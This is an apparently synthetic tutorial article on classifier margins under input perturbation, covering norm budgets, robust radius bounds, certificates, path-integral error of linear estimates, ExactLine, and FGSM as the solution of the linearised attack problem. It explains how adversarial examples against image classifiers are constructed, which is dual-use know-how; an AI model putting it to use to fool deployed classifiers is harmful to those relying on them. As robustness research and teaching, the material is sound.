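# First-order and exact bounds on how a classifier's margin changes under input perturbation

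## Margins, perturbations and the two kinds of bound

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Its margin at that input is the lead of the chosen class over the runner-up. A slight change to the input, called a perturbation, can shrink this lead, and the prediction changes once the lead falls below zero. For neural networks, a very small perturbation can be enough. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how the image network GoogLeNet classified a photograph by moving each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Researchers call an input deliberately altered in this way an adversarial example.

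The gradient at the original input gives a quick estimate of how far a perturbation of a given size can lower the margin. This estimate treats the network as linear. The true maximum decrease depends on how the network behaves at every point the perturbation can reach, and it can differ greatly from the estimate.

### Logits, margin and loss

Write the input as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. For a colour image there is one number per pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each class $j$ the classifier computes a score $f_j(x)$, the logit, and it predicts the class $c$ with the largest logit. The margin is

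$$g(x) = f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x).$$

The class $c$ is fixed as the prediction for the original input, so the margin $g$ can become negative when $x$ moves. The prediction does not change as long as $g$ stays positive. With three classes and logits of 4, 2.5 and −1, the margin is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

To turn logits into probabilities, the classifier takes the exponential of each and divides by the sum, which here gives about 81%, 18% and 0.5%. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class $y$. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write it in a form that makes its link to the margin visible:

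$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{f_k(x) - f_y(x)}\Big).$$

Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the loss nor the margin. With two classes and a correct prediction, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, so raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin $g$. With more classes, the loss and the margin are less closely related. A loss below $\log 2$, about 0.69, means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the prediction is correct. A loss above $\log K$, for $K$ classes, means that the prediction is wrong. For ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 does not by itself determine whether the prediction is right, which matters because most attacks work by raising the loss.

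The gradient $\nabla g(x)$ is the list of rates at which the margin changes as each input coordinate moves. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients for training, delivers it in one backward pass through the network. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the margin changes by approximately the inner product $\langle \nabla g(x), \delta\rangle$: multiply each rate by the corresponding movement, and add up. The loss has an input gradient too, and differentiating the formula above shows that it is a weighted sum,

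$$\nabla L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \,(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability given to class $k$. In the three-class example, if the first class is the true one, the runner-up carries 97% of the weight. Unless the third class has a much steeper gradient, the direction that raises the loss fastest is then almost exactly the direction that lowers the margin fastest.

### The size of a perturbation

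A norm measures the size of a perturbation $\delta$. The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single coordinate. The 2-norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a maximum-norm budget means no individual pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, though all of them may change at once.

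The most familiar budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist attack, uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes; *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks in that category. For the larger photographs of ImageNet the budget is 4/255, and a separate CIFAR-10 ranking allows 0.5 in the 2-norm. Each CIFAR-10 budget allows some perturbations that the other doesn't. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a 2-norm of about 1.74, more than three times the 2-norm limit. A 2-norm budget of 0.5 allows a single coordinate to move by half its range, which exceeds the maximum-norm limit.

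Norm budgets don't capture what a real adversary can do. Someone disguising malware, for instance, has to keep the program working and may not care how many bytes change. Carlini and colleagues call norm budgets "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend their use on the grounds that the definition is exact and that a network that fails against these small perturbations will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

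Each norm comes with a partner, the dual norm, which gives the largest linear change that a perturbation of size one can cause. If the gradient is $v$ and the budget is $\epsilon$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \langle v, \delta\rangle = \epsilon\,\|v\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

The 2-norm is its own dual, and the dual of the maximum norm is the 1-norm, the sum of absolute values. For example, let $v = (3, -4)$ with a budget of 0.1. Under the maximum norm, each coordinate can move by 0.1 in its most useful direction, so the largest change is $0.1 \times 7 = 0.7$. Under the 2-norm, the budget limits the length of the whole perturbation, so the largest change is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

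### The robust radius

The robust radius $r(x)$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

$$r(x) = \inf\{\|\delta\| : \text{the class predicted at } x+\delta \text{ differs from } c\}.$$

Some authors, including Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, call this radius the input margin, a name that is easy to confuse with the margin $g$. The margin $g$ is a difference between scores, while the radius is a distance between inputs. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times larger but leaves every prediction, and therefore every radius, unchanged. A large margin therefore indicates robustness only relative to how fast the margin can fall as the input changes.

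For a linear classifier, with logits $\langle w_j, x\rangle$ plus a constant, that relation is exact. The difference between two logits falls at the same rate everywhere, and Hein and Andriushchenko give the radius, when nothing else restricts the input, as

$$r(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_c - w_j\|_q}.$$

The minimum runs over all rival classes because the runner-up may not have the nearest decision boundary. In the earlier example with logits 4, 2.5 and −1, suppose the 1-norm of the weight difference is 60 for the second class and 250 for the third. The second class then overtakes the first at a maximum-norm distance of 1.5/60 = 0.025, and the third does so at 5/250 = 0.02. The third class needs a smaller perturbation, despite its lower logit, because its gap to the first class can close faster.

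No such formula exists for neural networks in general. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) recall that verifying robustness is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type, so no method is likely to do it efficiently in every case. They also proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the radius for perturbations measured in the 1-norm, where $n$ is the number of neurons. In practice, people compute a lower and an upper bound on the radius.

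### Bounds from above and from below

An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the prediction. If it finds one of size 6/255, the radius is at most 6/255, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on the altered image. The bound holds however the attack found the perturbation. A better attack may find a smaller one, which tightens the bound. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, run a pool of attacks on each image and keep the smallest successful perturbation.

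Now suppose that an attack with a budget of 4/255 finds nothing. The radius might be larger than 4/255, or it might be 1/255 and the attack searched in the wrong place. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that a failed attack at some radius does not guarantee safety at that radius, so the failure proves no bound. It can still count as evidence if there is reason to think the attack is good, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check. The evaluator builds a copy of the defended network, as close to the original as possible, with an adversarial example planted in it, and runs the same attack on the copy. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure on the original deserves little weight, though finding the example would not prove anything about the original either.

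Random trials are weaker still. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They call robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack succeeds, which no list of failed attacks can prove.

A certificate bounds the radius from below. It is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size, the certified radius, can change the prediction. Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence* that its validity does not depend on whether any search succeeds. Most certification methods are conservative because they replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, and then show that the original class wins throughout the larger set. If the class does not win throughout, the exception may be an output that no real input could produce. A failed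 certificate therefore gives no bound on the radius, and neither does a failed attack. If an attack succeeds at 6/255 and a certificate holds at 2/255, the radius lies between the two, and narrowing the gap requires either a successful attack at a smaller size or a certificate at a larger one.

The gap can be wide. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) reports that networks trained only to withstand attacks often had vacuous guarantees, meaning that certification could not rule out a successful small perturbation for any test image.

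The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Because the attack may have missed some adversarial examples, robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of inputs that are truly robust, and stronger attacks can only lower it. Robust accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the 2-norm budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

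### Piecewise linear networks

Many networks in this field are ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies the rectified linear unit $\max(0, t)$ to each result, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given input, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units does not change, the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into flat-sided regions, and the gradient of each logit is constant inside a region and jumps at the borders.

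A ReLU network is a linear classifier within the region containing $x$, so the exact formula applies there. Croce and colleagues compare the distance from $x$ to the nearest border of this region with the distance at which the linear formula, using the gradients at $x$, predicts a change of class. If the predicted change comes before the border, its distance is the exact robust radius. If the border comes first, the radius is only known to be at least the distance to the border, because the slopes are different beyond it and the linear formula may give too large or too small a value.

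For ordinarily trained networks, the regions are so small that the rule gives no meaningful guarantee. To address this, Croce and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes both the region borders and the decision boundary away from the training points. On some datasets, they could then compute the exact radius for up to 99% of the test points.

### Training against the worst case

The usual way to make a network more robust is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express it as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

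$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization finds weights that keep the resulting loss low on average over the data. In practice, training alternates between an attack that perturbs a batch of training images and an ordinary training step that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

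Mądry and colleagues point out that a low value of this objective guarantees a low loss for every allowed perturbation, because the objective takes the maximum loss over those perturbations. But nobody computes the inner maximum exactly. An attack finds one allowed perturbation, and the loss there is at most the maximum. Adversarial training therefore minimises an underestimate, which can shrink while the true maximum stays high. How much this matters depends on the attack.

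The two most common attacks in the literature are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). FGSM takes a single step from the original input, moving every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient there. PGD takes many smaller steps, computing a new gradient at each and returning to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it.

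FGSM takes much less computation than the other method, but it is not enough on its own because networks are not linear across the whole perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 can move an image across many regions, each with its own gradient. What can we conclude about all perturbations from the gradient at one point?

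## The exact change in the margin along a path, and the linear estimate of it

The gradient at a point accurately describes changes in the margin only near that point. Over a longer path, the change depends on the gradients at every point along the path and can be calculated exactly from them.

Move from $x$ to $x+\delta$ in a straight line, with $t$ running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The margin along the way is a function of one number, $\varphi(t) = g(x+t\delta)$. By the chain rule, its slope at $t$ is $\langle \nabla g(x+t\delta), \delta\rangle$. The total change of a function is the integral of its slope, so

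$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) = \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g(x+t\delta), \delta\rangle\,dt.$$

This is the exact path change. Hein and Andriushchenko begin the proof of their robustness guarantee with the same identity, written for each logit separately.

The linear estimate replaces $\nabla g(x+t\delta)$ with its value at $t=0$, $\nabla g(x)$. The integrand then no longer depends on $t$, so the integral reduces to $\langle \nabla g(x), \delta\rangle$. The estimate is exact if the slope is constant along the segment, or if its deviations from the initial slope integrate to zero.

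For a single known perturbation, subtracting the margin at $x$ from the margin at $x+\delta$ gives the same number as the integral. The integral is useful because it turns any bound on the gradients into a bound on the change in the margin, including at points where nobody has run the network.

Every smooth path from $x$ to $x+\delta$, not only the straight line, gives the same total change in the margin, but the path affects how that total divides among the input coordinates. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses such a division to explain predictions, in a method called integrated gradients. The method follows the straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. Each coordinate receives the part of the integral that comes from its own change, and these parts add up to the difference in output between the two images.

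They also give a simple case in which the gradient at the input misses a change in the output. The output of the one-input network $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at $x=2$ is zero, so a linear estimate made there predicts no change for a move back to $x=0$, although the output falls by 1.

### A worked example with two inputs

Take a two-class network with inputs $a$ and $b$, one ReLU unit, and the margin

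$$g(a,b) = 1 - 0.5a + 0.1b - 4\max(0,\; a+b-0.1).$$

At the clean input, $a=b=0$, the ReLU unit's input is −0.1, so the unit is off. The margin is 1 and its gradient is $(-0.5,\, 0.1)$. If each input can move by up to 0.3 (a maximum-norm budget), the largest linear decrease is the budget times the 1-norm of the gradient, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The linear estimate of the smallest margin is therefore 0.82, at the point $(0.3, -0.3)$.

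| Corner $(a, b)$ | Linear estimate of the margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.3) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.88 | −1.12 |
| (−0.3, 0.3) | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The estimate is exact at three of the four corners, including $(0.3, -0.3)$, where it gives the lowest margin. Someone who tested the network there would find that the estimate was correct and might well trust it elsewhere. At the fourth corner, $(0.3, 0.3)$, the ReLU unit is on, the true margin is −1.12, and the predicted class changes. This is the lowest margin on the whole square, because the margin in this example is a concave function, and a concave function on a square always takes its lowest value at a corner.

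Along the path to $(0.3, 0.3)$, the unit receives $0.6t - 0.1$, so it switches on at $t = 1/6$. Until then the slope is $-0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = -0.12$, and this first sixth of the path contributes −0.02 to the path integral. Once the unit is on, the gradient is $(-4.5, -3.9)$ and the slope is −2.52, so the remaining five sixths contribute −2.10. The total is −2.12, which takes the margin from 1 to −1.12. The linear estimate misses most of this decrease because it extends the initial slope of −0.12 over the entire path.

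A different path gives the same total fall in the margin but changes how much of it is due to each of $a$ and $b$. If $a$ moves first and $b$ second, the margin falls by 0.95 as $a$ moves and by 1.17 as $b$ moves, which again totals 2.12. On the straight line, 1.15 of the fall is due to $a$ and 0.97 to $b$.

The linear estimate also makes the radius ten times too large. Dividing the margin by the dual norm of the gradient gives a radius of 1/0.6 = 5/3. The margin actually falls fastest when both inputs rise by the same amount $r$. Once the unit is on, the margin is $1.4 - 8.4r$, which reaches zero at $r = 1/6$. The rule that Croce and colleagues use for linear regions avoids this error. The nearest region border lies at a maximum-norm distance of 0.05, well short of 5/3, so their rule guarantees a radius of 0.05 and does not guarantee anything beyond it.

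### The error for a smooth network

If the margin has continuous second derivatives, the error of the linear estimate has an exact formula as well. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $g$. The slope along the path changes at the rate $\varphi''(t) = \delta^\top H(x+t\delta)\,\delta$. A change of slope at $t$ affects only the part of the path still to come, which has length $1-t$. Adding up these effects, or formally integrating by parts, gives

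$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) + \langle \nabla g(x), \delta\rangle + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\delta^\top H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\;dt.$$

Curvature near the clean input therefore changes the margin more than the same curvature near the end of the path. Negative curvature makes the margin fall further than the linear estimate predicts.

Suppose that no eigenvalue of $H$ along the segment exceeds $K$ in absolute value. Then $\delta^\top H \delta$ lies between $-K\|\delta\|_2^2$ and $K\|\delta\|_2^2$. Since the weight $1-t$ integrates to one half, the error is at most

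$$\frac{K}{2}\,\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Halving the perturbation halves the linear estimate but cuts this bound on its error to a quarter, so the estimate becomes reliable for small enough perturbations. Whether a perturbation budget is small enough depends on the norm. For CIFAR-10, a 2-norm budget of 0.5 gives an error bound of 0.125$K$. A maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows a 2-norm of up to 1.74, so the error bound is about 1.5$K$, twelve times as large.

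The constant $K$ has to come from the network's weights. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive the Hessian for networks with smooth activation functions. For one hidden layer with weights $W$, the Hessian of the difference between two logits is

$$W^\top \operatorname{diag}\big(v \odot \sigma''(z)\big)\, W,$$

where $z$ holds the inputs to the hidden units, $\sigma$ is the activation function, $v$ is the difference between the two classes' output weights, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Only $\sigma''(z)$ depends on the image. Upper and lower limits on $\sigma''$ therefore yield limits on the eigenvalues that hold for every possible input. Deeper networks have one such term per hidden layer.

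Singla and Feizi have good reason to work with a difference between two logits instead of the margin. The margin contains a maximum over the rival classes, so it has a kink wherever one rival overtakes another, even if every logit is smooth. Its gradient at the clean input depends only on the runner-up, which may not be the rival with the nearest decision boundary, as in the earlier three-class example. Applying the estimate and its error bound to each rival separately and keeping the worst result avoids both problems.

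*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) applies the same argument to much larger changes, made by attacks that may set a few pixels to any value. A pixel has $C$ colour channels, each of which can move by at most 1, so the squared 2-norm of a change to one pixel is at most $C$. If the gradient with respect to that pixel changes at a rate of at most $\lambda$, the error of the linear estimate is at most $\lambda C/2$. A predicted decrease larger than this guarantees a real decrease.

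The measurements in that paper show that the estimate is poor at this scale. On images that an attack had already partly altered, they compare the gradient's prediction of the effect of setting one more pixel to its most damaging value with the true effect, found by running the network. The correlation between predicted and true changes in margin was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. The pixels with the largest predicted decreases in margin were among the worst predicted. On two ImageNet networks trained for robustness, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. On one CIFAR-10 network, the top pixels lowered the margin by 0.07, compared with a predicted 0.46.

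These changes can take a pixel across its full range, more than thirty times the step that a budget of 8/255 allows, so the correlations do not apply to the usual budgets. The gradient did better at identifying the most damaging of a pixel's eight extreme colours, succeeding in 26% to 36% of cases on the RobustBench networks, against 12.5% by chance. Choosing the colour requires only the signs of the gradient's values for the three colour channels, whereas predicting the change in margin requires their sizes to hold across the whole move.

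### Why ReLU networks err without curvature

Naively applying the Hessian formula to a ReLU network gives an error of zero, because every second derivative is zero inside each linear region and the borders between regions have no volume. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) notes that the Hessian vanishes away from the borders, but that a measurement that straddles a border can still detect bending. In the two-input example, the quantity $g(\delta) - 2g(0) + g(-\delta)$ would be zero if $g$ were linear. For $\delta = (0.3, 0.3)$ it is −1.12 − 2 + 1.12 = −2, although the Hessian at the clean input is zero.

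The slope along a segment through a ReLU network is a staircase: all of its change happens at the region borders, where the Hessian does not exist. If the slope jumps by $J_k$ at $t_k$, the jump acts on the remaining $1-t_k$ of the path, exactly as smooth curvature does. The error of the linear estimate is then

$$\sum_k (1-t_k)\,J_k.$$

The example has a single jump, from −0.12 to −2.52 at $t=1/6$. The error is $\tfrac56 \times (-2.40) = -2.00$, which equals the gap in the table.

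Smoothing the kink shows how the two formulas are related. The softplus function, $\frac1\beta \ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, is a rounded version of the ReLU that becomes sharper as $\beta$ increases. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, note that its second derivative can reach $\beta/4$, so bounds based on it diverge as the function approaches a ReLU. In the limit the second derivative is a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with area one, so it still contributes fully to an integral across the kink.

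If a softplus unit replaces the ReLU in the two-input example, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian is $K = 2\beta$, and the error bound for the move to $(0.3, 0.3)$ is $0.18\beta$. With $\beta=10$ the bound is 1.8 and the actual error is about 1.2. With $\beta=100$ the bound is 18, but the actual error is 2.0 and stays there as $\beta$ increases further. Smoothing can also improve the gradient at the clean input. With $\beta=10$ the unit is already partly on there, which moves the linear worst case to the correct corner, $(0.3, 0.3)$. With $\beta=100$ the unit is almost completely off, and the linear worst case is the wrong corner again.

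The same problem arises in related work. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) examines steps in a network's weights instead of its input. It attributes part of the error to units that change sign along the step and add curvature missing from the ordinary Hessian. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives an error bound for ReLU networks but must assume that the segment stays within one region.

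That assumption can fail completely for large perturbations. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) took the linear function that describes a network near an image and calculated perturbations that would change the class if this function held everywhere. All 54 perturbations left the linear region, and none changed the network's actual prediction. They were far larger than any usual budget, so the result shows little about perturbations of 8/255. The linear estimate overstated the drop in margin here but missed nearly all of the drop in the two-input example, so its error can go in either direction.

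The path integral still gives the exact change in the margin when the network has kinks, but the proof needs care. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the network is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the integral of its slope is 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove the identity for functions of limited steepness, which include ReLU networks, provided the gradient exists at almost every point of the path.

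A path that runs along a kink violates this condition. The function $\max(a,b)$ has no gradient anywhere on the line $a=b$, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as an example of how the integral can fail to be well defined. The slope in the direction of travel still exists, because $\max(a,b)$ grows at the same rate as $a$ along that line. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses one-sided slopes of this kind to extend the argument to ReLU networks. A segment meets only finitely many kinks, and ordinary calculus applies on each stretch between them.

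### ExactLine

For a ReLU network, the path integral is therefore a finite sum, and computing it mainly requires finding the kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm for this, ExactLine, which goes through the network one layer at a time.

Suppose that a straight segment from $Q$ to $R$ enters a ReLU layer. The value that reaches unit $i$ changes linearly from $Q_i$ to $R_i$, so it can cross zero only once, at the fraction

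$$\alpha_i = \frac{-Q_i}{R_i - Q_i}$$

of the way along. ExactLine computes this fraction for every unit, keeps those between 0 and 1, sorts them, and cuts the segment at each one. Layers that only multiply by weights and add constants require no cuts. On each piece, everything up to this point in the network is linear plus a constant, so the piece reaches the next ReLU layer as another straight segment and the algorithm can repeat the procedure there. Such functions preserve proportions along a line. A crossing 40% of the way along a piece in a deep layer therefore corresponds to a point 40% of the way along that piece in the original input. In max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each small window, the cuts fall where a different value becomes the largest. The maximum over rival classes in the margin works the same way.

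After the last layer, the gradient is constant on every piece. One backward pass at the midpoint of a piece gives its gradient, and the inner product with the displacement along the piece gives its contribution. If the cuts lie at $0=t_0 < t_1 < \dots < t_n = 1$ and $m_r$ is the midpoint of the piece that ends at $t_r$, then

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{n} (t_r - t_{r-1})\,\langle \nabla g(m_r), \delta\rangle.$$

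In the two-input example, the unit's input goes from −0.1 to 0.5 along the path to $(0.3, 0.3)$. The crossing fraction is 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, and the two pieces contribute −0.02 and −2.10, as before. The cuts also give the margin at every intermediate point. It is 0.98 at the kink and then falls by 2.52 per unit of $t$, so it reaches zero at $t = 5/9$. At that point each input has moved by 1/6, which is the true radius.

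Evenly spaced samples along a path can miss changes in a network's output between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran ExactLine on ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, and varied the distance to an approaching plane. Along one line, the network advised a weak left turn except on a stretch where it advised a strong left turn, and their samples had missed that stretch.

The algorithm's running time and memory use depend on how many kinks the segment crosses. With $l$ ReLU layers of $d$ units each, the number of pieces can grow in proportion to $d^l$. In practice most units stay on or off along the whole segment, and the algorithm often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On large ImageNet networks it took over an hour because of their very large max-pooling layers, and storing the intermediate values for thousands of cuts often needed hundreds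 of gigabytes of memory. Rounding errors shift the cuts slightly, so the result is exact only up to floating-point precision. The algorithm does not handle smooth activation functions such as tanh.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact sums to check how accurately people had been computing integrated gradients. People usually averaged the gradient over evenly spaced points on the path, beginning with the starting point. The linear estimate is this average with a single sample. In the two-input example, the true change is −2.12. One sample gives −0.12, two give −1.32, four give −1.92 and ten give −2.04.

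The usual advice was to add samples until the shares of all the pixels summed to roughly the right total. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed this advice for every test image on three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with a black image as the baseline, and compared the resulting shares with the exact ones. The mean relative errors were 25%, 24% and 45%. The shares can be this inaccurate even when their total is about right, because errors in individual shares can cancel in the sum.

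Exact computation needed one gradient per piece, on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 for the three networks. Sampling came within 5% of the exact shares with an average of 137, 150 and 269 gradients, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which gives the two endpoints half weight each, reduced these averages to 92, 92 and 223. Neighbouring pieces evidently have gradients similar enough for one sample to represent many pieces. The exact values were still needed to determine how many samples were enough.

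*Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts the pieces along a segment to measure how fully a trained network uses its capacity to bend. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces between test images and their adversarial versions.

### One line is not the whole ball

ExactLine is computationally feasible because a segment has only one dimension, but its results hold only for that segment. For a CIFAR-10 image with a maximum-norm budget, the allowed set has $2^{3072}$ corners, each at the end of a different segment from the image. The worst perturbation need not be at a corner, because the margin of a real network is rarely concave.

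The two-input example shows that an exact result along one line can miss a misclassification elsewhere. On the segment to $(0.3, -0.3)$, the worst case under the linear estimate, the changes in $a$ and $b$ cancel inside the ReLU unit. Its input stays at −0.1, so ExactLine does not divide the segment. It correctly finds that the margin falls by 0.18 and never drops below 0.82 there, but the network misclassifies the input at $(0.3, 0.3)$, which is off the segment.

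Hein and Andriushchenko turn the integral into a guarantee for every direction by replacing the gradients along a path with the largest gradient norm anywhere in the allowed set. An attacker needs only one good direction, and can choose it with the least computation by using the gradient at the clean input.

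## FGSM as the exact solution of the linearised problem

Suppose that the loss really were linear around the input, with gradient $v = \nabla L(x)$. An attacker with a maximum-norm budget $\epsilon$ would then have to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle v, \delta\rangle = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \sum_i v_i\,\delta_i.$$

The budget limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can choose the coordinates one at a time. The term $v_i\delta_i$ is at most $\epsilon|v_i|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $v_i$. The solution is the FGSM perturbation, and the rise it predicts is the budget times the 1-norm of the gradient:

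$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L(x)), \qquad \langle \nabla L(x), \delta_{\text{FGSM}}\rangle = \epsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_1.$$

FGSM therefore solves the linearised problem exactly, although it is only an approximate attack on the network itself. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) point out in *Adversarial flows* that the solution lies at a corner of the allowed cube and uses the whole budget in one step. Only the signs of the gradient matter, so a coordinate with a tiny gradient moves as far as the steepest one.

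Under a 2-norm budget the coordinates share one allowance, and it pays to spend more of it where the gradient is steep. The inner product is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient itself:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla L(x)}{\|\nabla L(x)\|_2}, \qquad \text{predicted rise} = \epsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_2.$$

The 2-norm version of FGSM is called the fast gradient method. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies it to networks that recover messages from noisy signals. For a loss gradient of $(3, -4)$ and a budget of 0.1, FGSM moves the input by $(0.1, -0.1)$, whereas the fast gradient method moves it by $(0.06, -0.08)$.

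### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced FGSM in 2014 and argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as was commonly guessed. For a linear score $\langle w, x\rangle$ with $n$ inputs and average absolute weight $m$, a sign perturbation with maximum norm $\epsilon$ changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with $n$ even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one.

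For a CIFAR-10 image, $n = 3{,}072$. With weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, each coordinate changes the score by about 0.0003, and together they change it by 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random, most would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical total would be 0.017, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 55. This is why random noise of the same size usually does little harm.

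They supported the argument with the error rates of several classifiers on FGSM images. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Classifier | Data | Budget | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
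| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. A radial basis function network is far from linear because it responds only near certain points, and its confidence on the inputs it misclassified was close to zero. The MNIST budget is a quarter of the pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that nearly every pixel is either ink or blank and that people can still read the altered digits. They preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images, so the CIFAR-10 budget isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

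The clearest example is a logistic regression that distinguishes threes from sevens. FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Because the classifier is linear, FGSM gives the worst perturbation in the allowed set.

For the deep networks, a high error rate shows that the sign direction is harmful, but not that the loss rises linearly along it. Goodfellow and colleagues also followed the logits of one digit along the FGSM direction and found conspicuously piecewise linear curves, with wrong predictions over a wide range of $\epsilon$. They then tested adversarial images made against a maxout network on softmax regression and a radial basis function network. When the maxout network and the other classifier were both wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time and the radial basis function network 54.3% of the time. They inferred that much of what the maxout network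 had learned resembled a linear classifier.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of the unperturbed image also grows with $n$, so the ratio of the change to the score need not grow. They enlarged images of threes and sevens from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate on clean images. Misclassifying 99% of the digits took a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. They also built a problem in which linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other, so an image has to turn visibly grey before it reaches the boundary.

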